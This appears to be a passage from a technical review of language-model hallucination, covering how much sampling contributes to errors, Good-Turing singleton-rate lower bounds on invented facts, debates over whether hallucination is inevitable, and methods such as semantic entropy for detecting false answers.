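Comparing sampling with greedy decoding measures the net effect of all random draws. This net effect includes draws of a strong second choice, which don't come from the tail, and subtracts the cases where sampling avoided a wrong answer that greedy decoding would have given. The tail could therefore cause some errors even if the measured difference is zero. Truncation tests isolate the tail better because they still sample among the most likely tokens. In La Rosa's experiment, truncation did not reduce errors at normal temperatures in models that were stable at those temperatures, although the margin of error was wide and the tasks did not require free recall.

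For post-trained models at temperatures up to 1, the evidence suggests that random draws of any kind account for a small share of hallucinations. In the closed-book test by Pan and colleagues, the net share is about 2% on average, or half a percentage point of a 26% failure rate. In the image test, it is 3% to 11%, depending on the sampling rule. The highest estimate, 21%, is based on figures for a single model, DeepSeek V3.1, in Roig's experiment. Temperature also made little difference in HalluHard, the benchmark of conversations with citations, even though its answers are long.

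For current assistants at default settings, sampling from the tail probably accounts for less than a tenth of the measured hallucination rate, though a share as high as a fifth is hard to rule out for some models. If 12% of a model's answers are wrong, a tenth of that is 1.2 percentage points.

When base models write freely, however, unlikely tokens could cause a substantial share of the errors. In the 2022 experiments with factual-nucleus sampling, greedy decoding produced far fewer unsupported names than top-p sampling, which had already removed the least likely tokens. Greedy decoding eliminates all random draws, so the reduction is not due to avoiding unlikely tokens alone, but sampling from the full distribution would probably have produced more errors than top-p.

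The share is zero wherever the test uses greedy decoding, as AA-Omniscience does for models that don't reason before answering.

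## Rarely stated facts and the lower bound on errors

Greedy decoding removed only about 2% of the failures in the closed-book test by Pan and colleagues, so nearly all had a cause other than random sampling. One possible cause is missing knowledge. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in a model's training data, the model may still have learned that everyone has a birthday and that it falls on one of 365 dates (leaving out 29 February), but it has no information about which one.

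Suppose the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, about 0.27%, and each date is a single token. Truncation can't help, because no date is less likely than the others. Min-p at 0.05 keeps all 365 dates, and top-p at 0.9 keeps 329 of them. Under top-p, the right date has a 329/365 chance of being kept and, if kept, a 1/329 chance of being drawn, so the chance of a right answer is still 1/365. Changing the temperature has no effect, because equal scores stay equal. Greedy decoding names the same date every time and is right for about one person in 365.

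A real model's distribution would be less even, since some dates come up in text more often than others. But this hardly improves the model's chance of being right unless the unevenness is related to the person in question. A model in this position can avoid a wrong answer only by not naming a date.

### Estimating what the training data left out

How often this happens depends on how much is missing from the model's training data. Nobody can list the missing facts, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often they will come up, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

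Suppose a corpus contains 20 statements of people's birthdays. Eight give Albert Einstein's, five Marie Curie's and three Ada Lovelace's, and the other four come from the obituaries of four private individuals. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone new is the number of people who appear exactly once divided by the number of statements, which is 4/20, or 20%. To see why, suppose that one of the 20 statements, chosen at random, had arrived last. Its subject would be missing from the other 19 only if that person appears once in the corpus, which is true of four of the statements.

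Statisticians call the true chance the missing mass. For a sample of $N$ statements, the estimate is too high by at most $1/N$ on average, whatever the distribution, though it can be further off in any one sample. With a million statements, the bound Kalai and colleagues use puts the estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability, but with 20 statements the bound is too loose to be useful.

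Applied to facts in training data, this ratio is the singleton rate. Its denominator is the number of statements, not the number of people. In the example, four of the seven people (57%) appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%. Kalai and colleagues write informally of 20% of birthday facts appearing exactly once, which could mean a share of people or of statements, but their theorem uses the share of statements.

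The number of singletons matters because it indicates how often text will mention people whom the corpus leaves out. A model need not get the singletons themselves wrong, since it could memorise all four obituaries and answer correctly about those people. Real models also fail on facts that their data did contain, as Ravichander and colleagues found with the universities of US senators, and those errors add to the ones this estimate covers.

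### Why good prediction leads to invented facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the Good-Turing estimate to derive a lower bound on hallucination. If 20% of the birthday statements in new text will be about people absent from the training data, a base model that predicts text well has to assign about 20% of its probability for birthday statements to such people. The training data doesn't indicate their birthdays, and only one of 365 possible dates is correct for each person, so close to 20% of the birthday statements the model generates will be false.

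The argument depends on the difference between predicting text and generating it. A phone keyboard's language model is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if it writes a whole sentence about what a named person ate last Tuesday, where and why, that sentence will almost certainly be false.

The lower bound holds only if the model is calibrated, and Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to pieces of information instead of tokens. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is naturally well calibrated on single words but writes mostly gibberish, so calibration at that level reveals little about facts.

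The bound gives different rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that appears only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of its statements about lunches. Most published articles appear in several indexes and on their authors' web pages, so references to them should have a low singleton rate. But invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations of early chatbots, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that those errors must have other causes, such as a model too small to store all its training data. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, because arithmetic has rules that a model can learn.

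### From generating statements to classifying them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived the same bound with a more general argument that also covers prompts and abstentions. They proved that a model that is bad at classifying statements as valid or invalid must also be bad at generating valid ones.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Half the items in the classification test are valid statements, each as common as it is in the training text, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random from $E$. Any base model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model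 generates an error, then

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. The classifier wrongly accepts every error above the threshold. Each such error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the misclassification rate.

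Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. If these make up a share $b$ of the training text, they make up $b/2$ of the test, so they contribute $b$ to twice the misclassification rate. The model's own total probability below the threshold differs from $b$ by $\delta$. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, because there are $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $b-\delta-|V|/|E|$, goes to errors. Adding the results for above and below the threshold gives the inequality.

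With prompts, the same inequality holds if $|V|$ is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong ones. The bound is nearly exact for birthdays that don't appear in the training data. If the model has to name a date, it gives each one a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date and misclassifies the entire valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 50%. No date has a probability above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $1-1/364$, or 99.725%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

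Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 75% of the training text but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Scaling up all their probabilities slightly would lower the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes at a rate of exactly $\delta$ as this scaling begins, so a model that can make this adjustment can keep lowering its loss until $\delta$ is near zero.

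The reduction also applies to errors not caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The two words before the gap are identical, so the model gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities in both sentences, and by a related theorem, its error rate is at least 50%. Base models, by contrast, rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that a good model can learn.

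### The bound for facts without a pattern

To get a number for birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question $c$ has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of every other question. The training data contain $N$ examples, each with a question and either its correct answer or an abstention. With a probability of at least 99%, any base model trained on them then satisfies

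$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

The terms are:

- $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate. A question counts as a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and abstentions don't count as answers.
- $2/\min_c|E_c|$, where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".
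- $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, an allowance for chance in the training sample.
- $\delta$, the miscalibration at the classification threshold.

The singleton rate enters the proof through questions the model never saw answered in training. The model has no information about the answers, so they can be treated as if they were chosen after training. The classifier will then be wrong on such questions half the time on average, whatever it does. Doubling the misclassification rate gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

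Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million training examples, the allowance for chance is 1.5 points, and the lower bound is 18% minus $\delta$. With one million examples, the allowance is 11.8 points, and the bound drops to about 8% minus $\delta$. With 100,000, the allowance is 33 points, and the theorem no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

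Kalai and colleagues also prove that the rate of these errors need not be much higher than the singleton rate. They describe a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. For other questions, it abstains at the same rate as in the training text and otherwise names a random date. The last column gives an upper bound on this model's error rate, which also holds with 99% probability.

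| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Lower bound, before subtracting $\delta$ | Upper limit for the memorising model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With enough data, the two limits almost meet at the singleton rate, but the number of possible wrong answers matters as much as the amount of data. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which makes the second term 200 percentage points and the bound uninformative. Because the theorem uses the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, a single yes-or-no question makes the bound uninformative for the whole set.

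### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods. Real data contain many, which should raise the error rate, so this assumption doesn't make the bound too high. The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when there are several ways.

The lower bound depends more on the assumption that facts have no pattern. Kalai and Vempala allow for some regularity in their version, and point out that a model might invent less about people who eat the same lunch every day, because it could learn the habit. Birthdays have almost no pattern, but a model can use a name, a date and a language to narrow down a person's profession or home town. It can guess facts like these better than chance, so its error rate on them could be below the singleton rate.

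The theorem also assumes that questions come up with the same relative frequency as in the model's training data. The 20% is therefore a share of questions in that mix, where famous people such as Einstein appear far more often than obscure ones. A base model could do much worse than its singleton rate suggests on a benchmark mainly about obscure people, which designers of hard closed-book tests tend to favour, and could do better if people ask mostly about famous ones.

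More data doesn't necessarily make singletons disappear. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections that follow a power law, with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a fact that appeared several times into a singleton. Outsiders can't check the singleton rate for most commercial models because they don't have access to the training data.

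### Why a model that abstains can escape the bound

The bound applies to models that imitate their training text closely, and a model that abstains whenever a fact is missing departs from that text. Suppose the text always answers birthday questions and the missing mass is 20%. A model that has memorised every answer it was trained on, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, makes no errors. It puts all its probability on responses above the threshold, but those responses make up only 80% of the text, because the text never abstains. The difference, $\delta$, is 20 points, which cancels the singleton rate in the bound.

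Adding abstentions to the training data doesn't produce this behaviour by itself. If writers decline to answer 10% of birthday questions, a calibrated base model declines about 10% of the questions whose answers it lacks and invents a date for the rest. It has learned how often people say "I don't know", which is unrelated to the gaps in its own knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*, because cleaning the data and adding abstentions might seem an obvious cure.

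They also write that models trained not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated". In the theorem, a calibrated model is one that matches the frequencies of its training text, not one that states its confidence accurately. The model that abstained on every missing birthday was 20 points off by the theorem's measure, but every answer it gave was right, and it could have stated its confidence in each one accurately.

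Post-training can therefore bring a model's error rate below its singleton rate, and the theorem sets no lower limit on the error rate of an assistant that abstains as readily as Gemini 4 Argon does. Many assistants still guess when they lack a fact, partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

### Experiments with controlled singleton rates

Testing the theory directly requires knowing every true fact and how often each appears in training, so researchers have used small models and data they could control. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and copied each fact a random number of times. Changing the distribution of copies changed the singleton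 rate. They trained each model on 10,000 facts drawn from this copied set, had it generate 10,000 more, and counted how many were false.

As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the singleton rate because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

The direction of this result fits the theory, but a bigram model is a poor test of the cause because it can't memorise a whole fact. It can start with one film's cast and finish with another film's year if the two entries share a director. The fewer duplicates among its 10,000 facts, the more entries it can mix up. Some of the rise may therefore come from this limitation rather than from facts missing from its data. Models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less, though Miao and Kearns report the same overall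 relationship.

They then fine-tuned four larger models, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models learned faster and hallucinated less when the rate was lower.

If miscalibration can offset the singleton rate, adding some deliberately might reduce hallucination, though the bound doesn't guarantee it. Miao and Kearns tried this by repeating a small part of the training data. On data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The same treatment made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and they improved, by 8% to 10%, only when the repetition came at the start of training. Repeating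 examples at both stages helped none of the four models.

The 40% figure is for biographies the model wrote without being asked about anyone in particular. After the repetition, the model assigned more probability to people it had learned well, so it probably wrote about them more often. That wouldn't help a user who asks about someone else. When the researchers prompted the model for particular facts, its error rate stayed at about the same level as before the repetition, while the error rate under ordinary training kept falling slowly.

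### Bounds from 2026

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound gets weaker as the training data grow. It assumes that there are at most $K$ true statements and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Its correction term is

$$\frac{K(n+1)}{\eta\,|U|}$$

where $n$ is the number of training statements, $|U|$ is the number of possible statements that are not among them, and $\eta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones. By the time $n$ reaches a million, the correction exceeds 100% whatever the value of $\eta$, and the bound is empty. Someone might conclude that enough data could eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala had removed $n$ from the correction only by adding a further assumption, that all unseen statements also have the same expected frequency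 in text. (The birthday calculation doesn't have this problem, since its allowance for chance shrinks as the data grow.)

Das and Srivastava avoid the extra assumption by starting from what they call the innovation rate, the probability that a model generates a statement absent from its training data. With a probability of at least $1-\eta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{innovation rate}\times\left(1-\frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

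With the same million true statements and trillion unseen ones, and $\eta$ at 1%, the factor in brackets is 99.99%. Almost everything new that the model generates is false, however much data it was trained on, because an unseen statement has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true and the model has no way to pick out the true ones.

The result depends heavily on that last condition. A model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that no one has written down before, and this would count as innovation without being an error.

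The new bound is also much weaker when Das and Srivastava convert it back into missing mass. They divide the missing mass by $K+1$, then subtract miscalibration and a small correction. With a missing mass of 20% and a million true statements, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is at most 0.00002%, and even miscalibration that small would reduce it to zero. The bound still holds in principle for any amount of data, but it is of no practical use in a case like this.

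In their main experiment, they trained models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. They then asked people and language models whether each new text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely followed the share that were new. A text that doesn't read like a review is closer to nonsense than to a believable falsehood, so the experiment is only loosely related to factual errors and is weak evidence about modern assistants.

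Theorists have separately studied whether a program that sees only correct examples can eventually stop making errors. At each step, an opponent reveals another string from an unknown language, and the program must produce a string from the same language that the opponent hasn't yet shown. The program isn't told whether it succeeded. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that if the possible languages form a countable collection, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, some program makes only finitely many errors.

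Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow errors to continue forever and limit their rate instead. If $W_t$ is the number of errors in the first $t$ steps, the program has a rate of at most $\beta$ when

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{W_t}{t}\le\beta$$

so that in the long run the share of errors never stays above $\beta$. A program that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but they are 1% of the first 10,000 steps and 0.1% of the first million, so its rate is zero. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some collections allow a rate of zero but not a finite number of errors. For every $\beta$ above zero, there is also a collection for which a program can achieve $\beta$ and nothing lower. In one collection, the opponent can prevent any program from ever being right.

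Breadth is the share of the language that the program eventually produces. For some collections of languages, no amount of hallucination increases the breadth.

Every collection that forces endless errors is uncountable. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, because each program is a finite piece of text, so endless errors are forced only when a collection includes languages that no program can define. The theory also doesn't limit how long errors can continue before they stop. It helps explain which limits come from learning only from correct examples, but it doesn't predict any real model's hallucination rate.

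### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They define truth as a function that assigns one correct output to every possible prompt, and they say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from that function on at least one prompt.

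Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. They list every model, at every stage of training, as model 0, model 1 and so on, and number every prompt in the same way. They then define the correct output for each prompt i to differ from what model i produces, so every model is wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they define the correct output for prompt i to differ from the outputs of all the models from 0 through i.

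The argument is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that every model gets some wrong. It shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, and it leaves open whether a model could be right about birthdays in this one. Xu and colleagues also give less artificial examples, such as listing all strings of length $n$ from a two-letter alphabet. The list has $2^n$ entries, too many for a current model to write out when $n$ is large. An unfinished list is an error by their definition, but few users would call it a hallucination.

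Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still almost never be wrong in use. A model that failed on every prompt longer than a billion characters, for instance, would fail on infinitely many prompts that nobody is likely to send. They prove that with enough good training data, and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes.

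The amount of training data needed could be enormous, because Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the correct answer to one prompt relates to the answer to another. The data would have to cover nearly every prompt that people are likely to send. That would shrink the missing mass to almost nothing, so their result is compatible with the Good-Turing bound. They set aside Kalai and Vempala's work as a case in which the training data and the real world have different distributions, but Kalai and Vempala assume that the two are the same.

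Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and output "I don't know" for everything else, so it would never hallucinate. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that their own bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable, despite the "must" in their title.

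Much of this dispute is about definitions. Xu and colleagues' formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination if it differs from the one correct output. But they also write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't cover models that can consult a database or other outside knowledge. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. In OpenAI's post about the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues distinguish accuracy from hallucination. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that any model could find, but a model can still decline to answer them.

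## Wrong answers that the model ranks first

A model can be wrong about facts in its training data. If it assigns a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, greedy decoding returns the wrong answer every time, and lowering the temperature makes the error more frequent. Asking again usually produces the same answer, so someone who checks a claim by repeating the question may conclude that the wrong answer is correct.

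### How a wrong answer gets the highest probability

Some false statements are more common in text than their corrections. Suppose a popular misconception completes 70% of the sentences about some topic in a corpus, and the truth completes the other 30%. A base model that matches the corpus's frequencies perfectly gives the misconception a probability of 70%. Sampling at temperature 1 then produces the misconception 70% of the time, and greedy decoding produces it every time.

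Similar names can have the same effect. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produced the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1% and "Volvo" 1.2%, even though the question contained the word "Volvo".

In other cases, the model represents the task badly. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and more facts about the word would not have helped it. The number that stands for a token such as EEP doesn't directly show which letters the token contains. To answer immediately, the model must already have learned how each token is spelled, and it must combine the counts before it writes anything. Writing the letters out first, as DeepSeek-R1 did, makes each letter a separate piece of text to count.

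### Asking the same question many times

Repeating a question can help separate these errors from tail draws and missing knowledge. Suppose a model has given a wrong answer and an investigator knows the right one. The investigator asks the question once with greedy decoding and 20 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation. The counts below are invented.

| Question | Greedy answer | 20 sampled answers | Likely cause of the error |
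| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote a famous novel? | Right | 19 right, 1 wrong | A draw from the tail |
| When was an obscure person born? | Wrong | 15 different dates, none right | Missing knowledge |
| Who made a certain bus? | Wrong | The same wrong company 20 times | A false top choice |

The model ranks the novel's correct author first, so greedy decoding would have avoided that error. No decoding setting makes the right birthday likely, but the model could look the date up or abstain. In the bus example, the wrong company stays ranked first at any temperature, so correcting the error requires a document to consult, a different way of working through the question, or further training.

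The patterns are not always this clear. By the Wilson interval, one wrong answer in 20 is compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 24%. A rate near the top of that range might come from one strong competitor outside the tail, which truncation would keep. More samples would help, because a strong competitor produces the same wrong answer repeatedly, while a tail of many unlikely names produces different ones.

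Missing knowledge can also lead a model to repeat one wrong answer. A model that has no information about a novelist's nationality may answer "American" every time because so many novelists in its training data are American. If it also answers "American" for invented novelists, the answer is probably a default guess. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong answers to it can't vary. Letter counting falls between repeating one wrong answer and giving many different ones, since DeepSeek-V3 alternated between two wrong numbers even though the word was in the prompt.

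Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so it doesn't always return the most common sampled answer. This matters little for short answers. On Gekhman and colleagues' obscure questions, the most common of 1,000 sampled answers was right 22.0% of the time, and the greedy answer was right 21.2% of the time. It could matter more when a model reasons at length, because an unlikely token early on can lead to a fluent wrong answer hundreds of tokens later.

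An error in the answer key would mislead the investigator, because a model that gave the true answer 20 times would have the same record as the one that named the wrong bus company.

### Detecting errors without an answer key

Someone who doesn't know the right answer can still measure how much the samples disagree. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this disagreement to find false sentences in long answers. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, then generated 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. Another model judged whether each new version supported each sentence in the original passage. If 15 of the 20 versions don't support a sentence, it scores 0.75, and a higher score means the sentence is more likely to be false.

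People marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly wrong. The researchers measured detection by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over different cut-offs. Random flagging would therefore score 73%. Methods based on GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 87.5% at best, and SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4%. A harder test left out entirely invented passages and counted only serious errors. On that test, random flagging scored 29.7% and SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2%, which means many of the sentences it flagged did not contain serious errors.

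For short answers, the samples have to be compared by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten, at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each one implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgment.
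3. Add up the probability of the answers in each cluster and calculate the entropy across clusters.

If $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability of cluster $c$ for question $x$, rescaled so that the clusters sum to one, semantic entropy is

$$SE(x)=-\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each cluster can replace $P(c\mid x)$. With the invented counts, the question about the novel has an entropy of 0.20. If the 20 answers to the birthday question included five dates that came up twice and ten that came up once, its entropy is 2.65, close to the maximum of 3.00. The bus question has an entropy of zero, as does any question that the model answers correctly all 20 times.

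Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They report an AUROC of 0.790, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5, and entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691. This grouping can go wrong. One model, asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The software treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the question.

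The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. Kim and colleagues use the word in a nearly opposite sense, for errors that persist when the question is reworded. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data, and say that their method does not help with them. They infer that arbitrary errors are a main category of error because semantic entropy beat detectors that could in principle find every kind. That inference is weak, since those detectors may have been poor.

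### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, ran a test similar to the resampling test. They compared each model's greedy answer with 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested how well several detectors distinguished right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions.

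| Detector | Errors that repeat | Errors that vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same classifier combined with one that uses a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

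Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, because the researchers selected those errors for their lack of variation. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary, which makes them look less reliable than the repeated errors. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors do not depend on disagreement between samples. All of them still did worse on repeated errors.

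The number of errors that count as repeated depends heavily on the temperature and the number of samples, so a rate of repeated errors means little without them. Suppose a one-token wrong answer has a probability of 90% and one other token has the remaining 10%. At temperature 1, all 15 samples would give the wrong answer 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8%, and all 15 samples would give it 83% of the time.

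As the Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, errors that varied became much less common, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors. One would expect this if larger models mainly fill gaps in knowledge. But wrong answer keys could also produce part of the pattern, because their number doesn't fall as models improve.

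Tan and colleagues do not determine the causes but suggest common misconceptions or biases introduced in post-training. One of their results is evidence against misconceptions as the main cause. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Two models trained on much of the same web text should share more of its common misconceptions than that, although the larger Llama model may have learned to avoid some. The low overlap also explains why adding a second model improved detection.

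### Combining token probabilities with meaning

Even when all the samples agree, the token probabilities may still indicate some uncertainty. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested this on seven sets of questions with Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), usually drawing ten answers at temperature 1. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers to a question fall into one cluster. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share where this happened ranged from 39% for a set of ambiguous questions to 99% for summaries of financial texts.

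These shares overstate how often a model repeated the same error. The software grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning. Two summaries that differ in a single figure can have nearly identical embeddings. In one AA-Omniscience question, for example, the hallucinated answer differed from the correct date, 15 December 2022, only in the year. The software could put ten answers with different years in one cluster.

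The researchers' token-based score combines the entropy among the most probable tokens at each step with how much the model's confidence varies between samples. Among the questions with only one cluster, the median score was higher for hallucinations than for acceptable answers in six of the seven sets. Depending on the set, 21% to 56% of those hallucinations still scored below the median acceptable answer. An uninformative score would put 50% of them there, so the score helped on some sets but not on others.

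On finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, semantic entropy detected GPT-4.1-mini's hallucinations barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. The token score reached 0.75, and a classifier trained on both kinds of signal reached 0.76. On the financial summaries, none of the 13 methods scored above 0.61 for this model. Classifiers trained on both kinds of signal came first or tied for first in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and question set.

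Raising the temperature to break up false agreement did not reliably help detect errors. Pawar and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster fell from 89% to 79%, and the combined classifiers' AUROC rose from 0.634 at temperature 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On the ambiguous questions, the AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.461 over the same range. Some of those questions have several acceptable answers, such as the number of jurors in a criminal trial, so extra variation need not be a sign of error. Each set had at most about 200 questions, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. The improvement on HotpotQA could therefore be noise, but the larger fall on the ambiguous questions is less likely to be.

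### Confident errors about known facts

A repeated error doesn't show whether the model lacks the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on questions that a model could answer. They selected trivia questions that the model answered correctly every time, both with greedy decoding and with sampling. Then they changed the introduction to the questions. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob take a hard test, and the text contains spelling mistakes. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

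They set the threshold for certainty at the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it. Post-training made the problem worse. With the child's introduction, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the Mistral 7B base model and at least 0.9 in its post-trained version. The two introductions tended to produce confident errors on the same questions, so these errors were not just noise. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

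Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) report a range of 9% to 43% in a follow-up, *HACK*. They also used steering, which adds a correction to the model's internal activity as it answers, to check their method of deciding what a model knows. Steering can bring out a fact that the model has stored but can't supply a missing one. It reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had passed the knowledge test and by less than 8% where it had failed. The difference supports the method, though steering left most errors on known facts uncorrected.

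Both ranges cover only errors on questions that the model could answer in another form, not all hallucinations, and the researchers chose introductions that would produce such errors. Still, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that errors on answerable questions are common, at least in small models. When the instructions asked only for an answer, two small models failed some questions but answered 62% of them correctly under at least one other wording or setting. However, trying many versions gives a model more chances to guess correctly, so the share of facts the models had learned would be lower than 62%.

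### Right answers that the model doesn't produce

Gekhman and colleagues looked for knowledge that almost never appears in a model's answers. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each at temperature 1. On average, greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions, and at least one of the 1,000 samples was right on 44.3%.

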